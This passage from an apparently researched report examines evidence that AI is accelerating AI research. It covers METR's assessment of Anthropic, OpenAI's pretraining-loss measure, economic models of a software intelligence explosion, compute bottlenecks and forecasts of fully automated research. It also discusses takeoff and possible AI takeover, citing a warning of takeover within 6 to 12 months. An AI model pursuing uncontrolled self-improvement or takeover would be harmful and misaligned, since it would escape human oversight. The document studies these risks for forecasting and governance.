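However, AI's share of the credit depends on the order of the calculation. Doubling the compute first makes progress 1.37 times as fast, and adding AI then raises this to 2, which gives AI 63% of the credit. Each input makes the other more useful, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain. The extra compute also may not be a rival explanation, since Anthropic might not have bought it without AI's help. Counting that compute as an indirect effect of AI is reasonable when predicting what happens if AI improves further, but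 counting it separately is better when predicting what happens if chips run short.

Progress may also have become easier for reasons other than more labour or compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the speedup came from reinforcement learning, which gave researchers a new way to turn effort into better models. The 2024 acceleration is a good precedent. If a similar advance helped in late 2025, AI would account for less of the speedup, and progress could slow again once researchers had used up the easy gains.

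### What outsiders can check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. For its main conclusions, outsiders are in this position:

| METR's conclusion | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
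| Anthropic's index has grown about twice as fast since October 2025 | They can fit their own lines to the published scores, but can't rerun the internal benchmarks |
| Training compute doesn't explain the acceleration | They can only make rough estimates from Anthropic's spending |
| AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration | Very little, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration in the next year | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks |

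Even if Anthropic published the hidden evidence, it might not settle the argument. METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are also very uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. The 80% figure is best treated as informed opinion.

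METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, so it relied on data that the company supplied. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had some reason to make its progress look fast to investors, though public concern about safety also gave it some reason to make that progress look slow.

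Outside access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold acceleration.

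### OpenAI's index and its pretraining data

OpenAI also has its own version of the index, OpenAI ECI. In its November report, OpenAI used it as a measure of research output, alongside lines of code and numbers of experiments. An index is more relevant than the other two because it measures the models that the research produces. The same score may not mean the same thing on OpenAI's index as on Anthropic's. Acceleration factors are easier to compare because they don't depend on the size of an index point, but they still depend on each company's choice of benchmarks, models and break date.

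OpenAI has published another measure, which doesn't use benchmarks. It tested how well 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The measure, log-perplexity, is an average across the text, and it is lower when the model gives each correct next piece a higher probability. A model that always gave the correct piece a 50% chance would score about 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would score about 0.51. OpenAI used base models, which have been pretrained on large amounts of text but haven't had the later reinforcement learning.

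*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an internal OpenAI model.

This is evidence that the acceleration is not confined to Anthropic or to tests that companies can train for. But the sevenfold figure doesn't mean that OpenAI sped up more than Anthropic, because nobody knows how many index points a given fall in log-perplexity corresponds to. The measure also misses gains from reinforcement learning, which drove much of the progress in 2024 and 2025. It therefore understates the old rate, which makes the new one look more dramatic by comparison.

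The figure doesn't show what caused the change either. Larger models and models trained on more code usually predict text better, so a few unusually large training runs since February could have produced much of the change. If OpenAI published the training compute and the share of code in the training data for each of the 13 models, outsiders could estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods.

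## From automated research to takeoff

METR's factor of about two could be a one-off gain or the start of a fast takeoff, which would look much the same at first. The outcome depends on two opposing effects. AI makes research faster, but every improvement uses up an idea, and the next idea is usually harder to find. Progress keeps speeding up if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty. Otherwise it would slow down, even if AI did all of the research.

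### The feedback loop as an equation

Economists already had equations for how research effort turns into new technology, and several groups have adapted them to AI. In a simple version, S is the quality of AI software, measured by the compute it saves. S doubles when better methods let a company train an equally capable model with half the compute. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, its percentage growth rate is

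growth rate of S = S^(−b) × (L^a × K^(1 − a))^c

- L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- K is experiment compute.
- a is the weight of labour relative to compute, between 0 and 1. At a = 0.5 they matter equally, and four times the labour with the same compute doubles the combined research effort.
- c is how strongly extra effort speeds up progress. At c = 1, twice the effort makes S grow twice as fast. It is lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work.
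- b is how fast ideas get harder to find. At b = 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth that the same effort produces by 29%.

When people supply all the labour, better software doesn't add to L. A fixed staff with a fixed number of chips would make slower and slower progress, so companies keep hiring and buying chips. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites evidence of this pattern in many industries, where research effort has risen while its productivity has fallen. Progress can still speed up if effort grows fast enough, for example because more people can work in parallel and build on shared results.

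Now suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does. If better software halves the compute needed to run one AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so L rises in proportion to S. With K fixed, the equation becomes

growth rate of S ∝ S^(ac − b)

Growth speeds up if ac is greater than b and slows down if ac is less than b. The table shows both cases, and the case where ac equals b, for a = 0.5 and c = 1. In all three, the first doubling of S takes six months.

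| Doubling of S | b = 0.3 (speeds up) | b = 0.5 (steady) | b = 0.7 (slows down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Fifth | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth | 1.7 months | 6 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

In the first case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. That can't happen, so b would have to rise or a and c would have to fall before then. In the last case, AI also does all the research, yet the tenth doubling takes more than three times as long as the first. An intelligence explosion would follow only if ac is greater than b, although I. J. Good thought it would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

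A sudden fourfold increase in labour would double the growth rate in all three cases, so a measured doubling is compatible with any of them.

### Cotra's calculation

In November 2026 Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic assessment, worked backwards from the doubling to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers:

1. AI has made overall progress about twice as fast.
2. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. They must improve 2.5 times as fast if they normally supply two thirds of progress, and three times as fast if they supply half. To allow for uncertainty about the doubling and its cause, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
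3. Better algorithms come from labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and experiment compute has stayed on its old trend, the speedup of labour has to be the square of the speedup of algorithms, which is 4 to 9.
4. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup needed today is higher, perhaps about 10.

A tenfold speedup here means every researcher does everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. Hiring nine more people for each researcher would achieve much less.

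The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table starts with algorithms improving 2.5 times as fast, changes one assumption at a time, and leaves out the allowance for new ideas getting harder to find.

| Assumption | Labour speedup needed |
|---|---|
| Starting case: algorithms supply two thirds of progress, labour's weight is 0.5 | 6.3 |
| AI causes only half of the extra progress | 3.1 |
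| Algorithms supply only half of normal progress | 9 |
| Experiment compute is also double its old trend | 3.1 |
| Labour's weight is 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Labour's weight is 0.3 | 21 |

The required speedup depends most on labour's weight, which nobody knows well. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt uses a weight of 0.55, which would require a speedup of about 5.3, but he finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. He thinks the AI Futures Project's forecasting model would require about 8. Anthropic's April estimate implied roughly 40, ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported. With the other assumptions unchanged, a requirement of 40 would mean a weight of only about 0.25.

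Greenblatt applies the 0.55 only to progress in algorithms, while Kwa (2026) applies it to overall progress. If algorithms account for two-thirds of overall progress, as Greenblatt has it, Kwa's overall speedup would be about 1.5 instead of 1.77.

The trades in OpenAI's November survey, losing 40% of a team's headcount or 30% of its compute, give a rough check on labour's weight. If the two losses would hurt the team equally, the weight is about 0.41 and the speedup needed is about 9x. That is closer to Cotra's assumption than to Anthropic's.

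If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew along with AI's help, researchers needed much less of a speedup. Raising both labour and experiment compute to 2.5 times their trend would be enough to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast.

The allowance for harder ideas in step 4 also depends on how long AI has been driving the faster pace. Suppose algorithms normally improve threefold a year and now improve 2.5 times as fast, with a and b at 0.5 and c at 1. After three months, algorithms would be 1.5 times as good as on the old trend, and keeping up the pace would take about 9 times the labour instead of 6. After a year, they would be 5 times as good, and keeping up would take about 32 times the labour. Cotra's figure of 10, which she calls very uncertain, therefore fits best if AI became the main cause only recently or if ideas get harder slowly.

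She also points out that it roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their uplift at about 12 times. This is weak support, because "12 times" can mean different things. Redwood Research distinguishes how much AI speeds up all of a person's work from how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without it. Someone who spent last week having agents build charts that nobody needed could honestly report 2 on the first measure and 12 on the second.

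The same steps reduce the benefit when the calculation runs forwards. *My picture of the present in AI*, also from 2026, estimates that a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to algorithms, and algorithms are only part of progress.

If AI keeps improving, the uplift should keep growing, and Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But even an exact figure for today's uplift would give only the present value of L. The extrapolation also needs ac to be greater than b, or L to grow faster than S.

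### Does fixed compute cap the gains?

The equation assumes that labour can always partly make up for a shortage of compute. Many sceptics of a fast takeoff reject this. They argue that even clever ideas have to be tested, and that a million AI researchers sharing one cluster would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

The disagreement comes down to the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between labour and experiment compute. It is below 1 if they are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, and above 1 if they are substitutes. The equation above has σ = 1. The table shows how much total research effort rises when labour grows and compute doesn't, with equal weights:

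| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.0-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 32-fold | 266-fold |

At σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can do more than double the effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for an AI that can fully replace human researchers. In the notation used here, progress keeps accelerating under these conditions:

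| Labour and compute | Condition |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | c greater than b |
| In between (σ = 1) | ac greater than b |
| Complements (σ below 1) | b below zero |

A negative b means that ideas get easier to find, so a fixed team of people could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so if labour and compute are complements, a takeoff driven by software alone almost certainly fizzles out. If they are substitutes, such a takeoff is possible even with b = 0.7, the value at which progress slowed in the earlier table.

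Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during this period. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should respond by buying much more compute per researcher. The companies did, and the first estimate of σ was 2.58, well into the range for substitutes.

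But the largest models also grew much larger. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, the relevant cost is that of one such experiment, which rose faster than their pay. Adjusting for this lowered the estimate to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

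The data can't show which estimate is right, partly because there were only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio changed a lot over the decade, both estimates could be badly wrong.

Whether better ideas can overcome the limit depends mostly on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a researcher can learn what a method does at full size from a run a thousandth as big, the same chips allow a thousand times as many tests. A fixed ability to predict from small runs doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, but AI might get steadily better at it. TasteVal partly supports this view, since Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best experts' results with less than half the experiment compute. However, its tasks were small,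 and it didn't test whether the methods would still work in a frontier model.

Some evidence suggests that many would not carry over. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that pretraining methods improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best new methods help only at large scale, AI researchers with a fixed cluster would eventually run out of improvements they could use. But companies may have found such methods because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for others. In that case, researchers could do more with fixed compute than the past record suggests.

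In practice, compute isn't fixed. Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year. With compute weighted at 0.45, that growth alone would raise research effort 1.6-fold a year. A company with eight times the compute and a researcher uplift of 3.5 would do research about five times as fast, before accounting for new ideas getting harder to find. Some of the growth in compute only offsets that rising difficulty, as it always has. AI researchers also need chips to run on, and those chips can't be used for experiments at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

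METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic in the next year, which Mowshowitz treats as a central result. This is some evidence against a hard cap. But even at σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour would raise effort 1.8-fold, so a company could see real gains for a while before the cap became obvious.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether the loop is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers, and the result has to be greater than 1:

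1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, or c/b in the notation above. They estimate that both have grown about threefold a year, so the return is 1.
2. The second number is how much one more point on Epoch AI's capability index adds to research effort. There is almost no direct evidence on this.
3. The third is how much better algorithms raise the index. Their figure of 6.5 means that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

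The second number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made research about 15% more productive.

A return of 1 means that b equals c. In that case, running more copies of the same AI on the same chips could not sustain the acceleration, because ac is less than c when a is less than 1. The AI would also have to become a better researcher, so that L grows faster than S.

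For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. This gives 9% a point, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. This calculation also counts a gain in labour as a gain in all research effort. With labour weighted at 0.55, the 9% would fall to about 5%.

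But the gain per point could have risen recently. If uplift doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The 15% threshold is no more certain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as in one of the other estimates they list, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%. The 9% estimate would pass that threshold, but the 5% estimate would not. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests, the threshold would be higher than 15%.

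An acceleration could also start and then stop. Part of the training process might be close to its limit. For example, a chip routine that already runs at half the maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. AI might also improve mainly at tasks with a clear score, which could speed up some AI research for a while without making AI much better at, say, choosing drug targets. Slower feedback through the economy could keep progress going, since better AI brings in more revenue to pay for chips and data. Local opposition to data centres could weaken that feedback.

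In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists who wrote the paper, called its numbers a very loose first draft. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How far software alone could go

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to estimate how much progress the loop could produce. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates software progress from the point where AI can fully automate AI research. The results depend on how much automation initially speeds up software progress, the returns to software research, how quickly the benefit of adding parallel researchers falls off, and how far software is from its physical limits.

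Even a rapidly accelerating process ends when nothing is left to improve. If only a 64-fold improvement were possible, the accelerating case in the first table would stop after six doublings, or a little over two years.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into one. These are years of total progress at recent rates, including the part that normally comes from more compute. If algorithms supply two thirds of that progress, software alone would have to make four and a half years' worth of its usual gains to match three years of total progress.

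These are informed guesses, because nobody has observed a fully automated AI company and the returns to research are as uncertain here as in the economics paper. Even the middle of the range would be a very fast takeoff by historical standards, though far short of the infinite growth that the simple equation allows.

### What the experts at CSET's workshop disagreed about

The workshop that CSET held in July 2025 brought together people from AI companies, universities, government and civil society. Those with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people in every field, and the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still below human level in some important areas. The workshop report describes four ways in which automation could go:

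| Path | What happens |
|---|---|
| Explosion | A small boost, perhaps 20%, grows to 10-fold, 100-fold and then 1,000-fold as AI takes over more of the work |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more and more of the work, but each gain is too small to keep progress accelerating |
| Amdahl's law | AI never automates some necessary tasks, and people doing them set the pace |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do |

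The first two paths differ in whether ac exceeds b. In the other two, AI never supplies all the labour, so the version of the equation in which L rises with S doesn't apply.

The participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should start preparing for it. They found it much harder to name evidence that would change each other's minds. Someone who expects fast progress can treat a weakness in today's models as a fault in the models' tools that engineers will soon fix, while someone who expects a plateau can answer that the tasks AI has automated so far were unusually easy to specify and check. The speedup measured at Anthropic a year later, for example, fits an explosion best, but each of the other three paths could also begin with a speedup.

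CSET still thinks better data would help, and some of its proposed measurements would test particular disagreements. If people at AI companies keep finding new work that AI can't do, that would support the expanding pie. If companies use a growing share of their experiment compute for tests that AI designed, that would suggest they trust its research judgement. Tracking how much data AI needs to learn an unfamiliar task would help show whether success in AI research will quickly carry over to fields such as medicine.

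Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the numbers in their equation, especially the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the split of research spending between people, experiments and running AI. A company could test the compute bottleneck directly by randomly giving some teams more labour and others more compute. It would be much cheaper to ask managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Labour and compute are strong complements if doubling either alone would barely help but doubling both would double the pace.

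CSET ranks research tasks from lowest to highest as engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting a whole programme's strategy. In 2025 it knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and it warns that clear signs of progress there may appear only shortly before full automation.

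## Forecasts of when the milestones will be reached

Forecasters estimate when these milestones will be reached by extending a measured trend to a chosen level, by simulating research with equations like those used to model takeoff, or by asking people who follow the subject. Many published forecasts combine these methods. With any of them, a small change in how the milestone is defined can change the predicted date by years.

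### Extending a trend

The best models of autumn 2026 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Suppose an AI could run research projects once its time horizon reached a working month (160 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours). Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, models would get there on these dates:

| Level | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
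| Working month | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| Working year | July 2028 | March 2030 |

New data can narrow down the doubling time of AI time horizons. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs to replace a company's programmers, so that threshold is harder to estimate. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered its estimate of the threshold, which was one reason Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder (the date he thinks it is equally likely to arrive before or after) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

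When revenue is used to forecast AGI, the date depends on how much revenue is taken to show that AGI has arrived. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the whole world economy, around the end of 2031. It would reach $10 trillion about 20 months earlier.

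By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate the trend in coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives software engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double, because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help. If uplift is 1.7 and the extra 0.7 doubles every six months, uplift would reach 5 in about 15 months and 20 in about 29 months. A fourfold disagreement about how much uplift the milestone requires would then move the forecast date by little more than a year.

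### Simulating the research

A plain trend line leaves out the feedback from better AI to faster research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, describes a small simulation that includes it. The main quantity is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, so by Amdahl's law their labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. Faster research and more chips raise effective compute, which raises f in turn:

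ln(f / (1 − f)) = v × ln(E / E₅₀)

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly more capable models take over more work. Kwa ran the simulation many times with values drawn from ranges he found plausible, and the median run passed 99% automation in 2032. He thinks 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. With a value near the middle, 2.85, the formula gives:

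| Share of tasks automated | Labour speedup | Effective compute, relative to the 50% level |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 3.7 | 17 |
| 90% | 10 | 520 |
| 99% | 100 | 490,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 350 million |
| 100% | No limit | Never reached |

Going from 90% to 99% automation takes more than 900 times as much effective compute. At the simulation's starting growth rate of about 13-fold a year, this increase would take another 2.7 years, although research would be moving much faster by then. The simulation never reaches full automation because Kwa deliberately assumed that AI only approaches 100%.

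The AI Futures Project's own simulation does allow full automation of coding. It has 33 parameters, while Kwa's model has eight. Kwa found that one of the 33, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His own forecast is less sensitive to its assumptions. Even if ideas get harder to find much faster than he expects, the median moves only to 2034. He thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

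Nobody can test such a simulation on the past, since AI did very little AI research before 2025. A newer estimate allows a limited check. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25–50% of the tasks in January 2026. In July he estimated an uplift of about 2.5 at Anthropic, which corresponds to AI doing 60% of the tasks. At 13-fold growth, a company starting at 50% would have reached 60% by about June, but one starting at 37.5% would have needed until early 2027. If his July estimate is right, either Anthropic started near the top of his range or progress in the simulation is too slow. Kwa puts little weight on the exact year.

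### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's whole research staff. They got these results:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Simulation, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
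| Uplift gained per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

All of the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

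METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI's help alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November. The February date comes from the few runs that did reach it, so if METR's estimate is too high, the filter has thrown away the better runs. Requiring the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May as well makes the forecast later, because it rules out some of the fastest growth.

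In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts METR's report as evidence about automated AI research but not about what comes after it. An AI that outdoes every AI researcher might still lack the data it needs to outdo every surgeon or lawyer. The report gives people who expected progress to stall at that point no reason to change their minds, since METR didn't study what happens afterward.

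### Asking people

Forecasters can also weigh the evidence and estimate a probability, as Jack Clark of Anthropic did in May 2026 for an AI that trains a more powerful successor by itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives his estimate as more than 60% by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives roughly 60%, along with 30% by 2027, and reports that he relied mainly on benchmark trends. If the 30% runs to the end of 2027, these estimates imply about a 43% chance of it happening in 2028 if it hasn't happened before then.

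In November, other forecasters moved their dates earlier. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

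The newest large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), was published in June, before METR's report. In it, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) revised the AGI forecasts they had made the previous summer. Asking the same question again makes it easier to tell a change of opinion from a change of definition.

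These are the main dated forecasts, with the event that each one is about:

| Forecast | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Below 50% in 2027 |
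| OpenAI's target | AI that carries out research projects largely by itself | March 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Clark | AI that trains a stronger successor with no human involved | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| METR's simple model | AI that can do 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 |

The 2027 and 2032 forecasts differ partly because the forecasters disagree, but also because 99% automation is a very demanding milestone and Kwa made his forecast nine months before METR's report. Mowshowitz points out that people also forecast when human decisions will no longer matter and when AI will visibly take over. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's warning of a possible takeover within 6 to 12 months belongs with these, not with forecasts of when AI will do research by itself.

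### How earlier forecasts did

OpenAI met its intern target in the month it had named, but it used its own loose definition, so the result shows good planning more than accurate forecasting. OpenAI also forecast that 2026 would bring very small discoveries, which was much too cautious, since its models proved the local smoothing conjecture that October.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, is the most carefully graded forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. The two can differ because the median depends on the whole spread of probabilities. For example, a forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, gives each of the next three years 12%, and spreads the rest over many later years has 2027 as the most likely year and 2030 as the median.

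Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with what happened:

| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached it by October |
| Growth of METR's 80% time horizon | 1.04 times the pace of their model's central path, but 0.66 times that of the published graph, which contained an error |

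The main estimate was that progress had gone at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The scenario covered 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027, so at that pace its events would take about 51 months and end in mid-2029. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. By July, newer data had raised the main estimate to about 75%.

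In February they also thought AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted, but in November Lifland and colleagues judged that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario therefore predicted faster progress on benchmarks than occurred in 2025, and it may have underestimated the research speedup, which matters most for its ending. The second conclusion depends on METR's estimate.

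Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public did worst and AI experts somewhat better. Most people on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved maths problem of Millennium Prize standard was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Company leaders tended to be slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

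Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Lifland and colleagues used a speedup of 1.2 for May, which is within this range, and 1.7 for November, which is well above it. Tadepalli calculates that the answers in OpenAI's staff survey imply a speedup of only 1.10 to 1.12, slightly below the range, though he expects the true figure to be higher.

### Why forecasts move together

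Most of the five methods in the November update depend on Anthropic's data, METR's analysis of it, or both, so they are not five independent checks. Forecasters outside the group read the same report and use each other's models. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster compared his median dates with those of the AI Futures Project, then corrected himself after looking at his numbers more closely. If METR had made a serious mistake, many of the published dates would be wrong in the same direction.

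Tadepalli calls the recent revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of automated research in 2027 and thinks a coming report is equally likely to show fast or slow progress. If a fast result would raise the forecast to 50%, a slow one should lower it to 10%, so that the average stays at 30%. A forecaster who would lower it only to 25% should have started at 37.5%, the average of 50% and 25%.

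He thinks forecasters have also neglected contrary evidence. Google's newest Gemini models have caught up with the public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which is surprising if the lead now depends on having better internal models. The self-reports from Anthropic's staff also lead to odd conclusions. He calculates that if AI really made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than lose its frontier models.

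Mowshowitz instead explains the revisions as many people catching up on changes they should have made months ago. This fits Todd's finding that most forecasts were too slow, and it would make the revisions look one-sided even if the new dates were right. Some dates have also moved later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in December 2022. By February 2026 it was 2029 for full automation of coding alone. Some of his earlier changes are hard to interpret because his median of 2050 in early 2020 was for human-level AI, while his median of 2030 that November was for the "point of no return".

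### Settling whether it happened

Anthropic predicted that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would exist by early 2027. That phrase cannot be checked as it stands, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines an explicit test for it. Greenblatt judged that AI was very unlikely to pass the test by then, but more likely than not to do so within ten years.

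Clark's forecast could have a test like this:

1. By 31 December 2028, a company gives an AI system a computing budget and the instruction to train a better model.
2. Until training ends, nobody changes the code or data, chooses an experiment or gives the system a hint. People may stop a run for safety, but a restarted run counts as a new attempt.
3. The new model beats the old one on tests that outsiders chose beforehand and kept secret.
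4. The new model then trains a better successor under the same rules.
5. Outside examiners read the full logs, and the company reports every failed attempt.

Others might reasonably drop the fourth condition, since Clark's forecast is about one successor and the condition could delay the date by months. The test also needs a rule for cases where a company has such a system but never lets it try. Counting these cases as failures makes the result easy to determine, but it also makes the forecast partly about company policy. Accepting indirect evidence of ability instead would bring back the disagreements the test was meant to prevent.

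With an agreed test, anyone can score the forecast. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Clark's 60% would score 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. One score is little evidence of skill, because someone who gives 60% to ten events should expect about four of them not to happen. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% is a range across several people, so scoring it requires each person's own probability.

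## Company thresholds tied to automated research

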